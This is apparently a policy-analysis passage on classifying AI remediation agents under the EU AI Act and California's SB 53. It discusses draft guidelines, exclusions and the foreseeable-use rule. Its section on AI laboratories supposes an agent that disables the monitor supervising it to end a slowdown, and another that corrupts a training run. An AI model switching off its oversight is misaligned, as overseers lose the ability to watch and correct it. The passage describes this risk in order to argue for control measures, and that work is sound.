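One argument against high-risk status is that the agent's maker intends it to restore an online service, which looks like automation or service efficiency. The Commission excludes systems that improve the service quality and operations of critical digital infrastructure, such as those for handling trouble tickets or optimising the network. The Act's history also supports this view. Digital Watch's *The AI Act’s fine line on critical infrastructure* reports that members of the European Parliament wanted to distinguish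 management systems from safety components while they were working on the bill.

The phrase "not necessary in order for the system to function" does little to settle whether the agent is in scope. A region with engineers on call can run without the agent, so the agent meets this part of the description, as a fire alarm does. If the company later dismisses the engineers and can no longer run the region without the agent, the description, read literally, stops covering the agent even though its failures have become more dangerous. In the Commission's examples, a system that spots heavy objects on weak bridges is in scope, and the explanation adds that managing the bridges does not require it. Yet a system for analysing traffic flow is out of scope partly because traffic systems can work without it.

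An agent that only restores online services is probably not high-risk under the draft guidelines, because they define safety functions in terms of physical harm and damage. This is less certain under Article 6(1b) when lives depend directly on the service.

The answer changes if the agent also looks after physical equipment. One of the six safety functions that McCann FitzGerald lists is controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function. An agent that restarts the program controlling a data centre's fire alarms seems to fit. Moving traffic could also become a safety function if the agent does it to stop servers overheating after a cooling failure. A cloud company that wants to keep its general repair agent out of the high-risk class should give those jobs to a separate system and remove the permissions for them from the agent's role.

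The exclusion for cybersecurity would cover an agent that only isolates hacked servers, but not one that also repairs ordinary outages, because that agent's purpose is not solely cybersecurity. An agent outside the exclusion is a safety component only if it meets the definition.

### What approval and disclaimers change

According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft makes the intended purpose decisive, and a maker cannot avoid high-risk status just by requiring a person's approval. This is in some tension with the grid example, where the Commission gave weight to the fact that the system only sends warnings. The two are compatible if giving advice and acting with approval are different purposes, but that distinction is hard to draw for an agent that needs only one click to turn its advice into a repair.

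Classification also depends on more than the purpose a provider states. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk if high-risk uses are reasonably foreseeable and the provider has not expressly and consistently excluded them. Suppose the maker of a coding assistant forbids its use on safety systems in the contract but advertises it for "any outage, anywhere". The exclusion is express but not consistent. If an engineer at a critical entity then uses the assistant to repair a failed fire alarm controller, the maker may have supplied a high-risk system.

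All of this could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, seven weeks before the EU adopted the amended definition. The Commission accepted comments until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Even a final version would not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

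The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. McCann FitzGerald notes that a high-risk system already in use by then stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. A remediation agent may not stay exempt for long, because makers of these agents often replace the model or give the agent permission to act alone, and either could well count as a significant change.

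### Agents inside AI laboratories

An AI laboratory's remediation agent may be able to alter the systems that train, serve and monitor AI models. Repairs to the serving systems resemble those at any cloud company, but repairs to the training and monitoring systems can do harm that no customer notices.

Suppose a laboratory's agent resumes a failed training run from a saved copy but selects the wrong data settings. The run continues and the alarm clears, but the error becomes part of the new model, and correcting it may require repeating weeks of training. Or suppose a monitor that checks the laboratory's agents for suspicious actions falls behind and slows down the service, so the agent switches the monitor off. Every measurement that customers care about improves, but the agent now works without supervision, even if it only meant to end the slowdown.

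The agent's declared purpose would not reveal this danger, since "keeping the servers running" accurately describes its job, and neither would a record of harmless restarts. Laboratories' safety frameworks have relied largely on capability. As Feng and colleagues describe them, both Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set risk thresholds by whether a model can autonomously complete certain long tasks, such as AI research. Feng and colleagues object that an agent that succeeds after one simple approval may be about as risky as one that succeeds alone. Under a capability threshold, a model that reads logs is also classified the same as a copy of it that can switch off monitors.

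California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, does address internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the law counts an incident as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and if it happens in certain ways, such as a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

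A remediation agent that disabled its monitor to escape control could fall under these rules if the possible harm was large enough. An agent that deleted a region by mistake probably would not, however expensive the outage, because mistakes are not among the listed ways of causing harm. SB 53 has no separate category for remediation agents and does not require a laboratory to list which of its agents can change training runs or monitors.

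The permission ceiling would show the danger if somebody counted the monitors among the systems the agent can change. AWS comes close to this in its matrix, which lists an agent disabling human oversight mechanisms as one of the main concerns for scope 4. But a scope 2 agent could do the same if an engineer who was thinking only about the slowdown approved the change.

A laboratory can remove this danger by keeping each agent's monitor outside that agent's role and having people repair it. Monitor outages will then last longer, and the laboratory must decide in advance whether its agents may keep working during them. Pausing the agents is safer, but if the monitor fails during a larger outage, engineers will have to end that outage without the agents' help.
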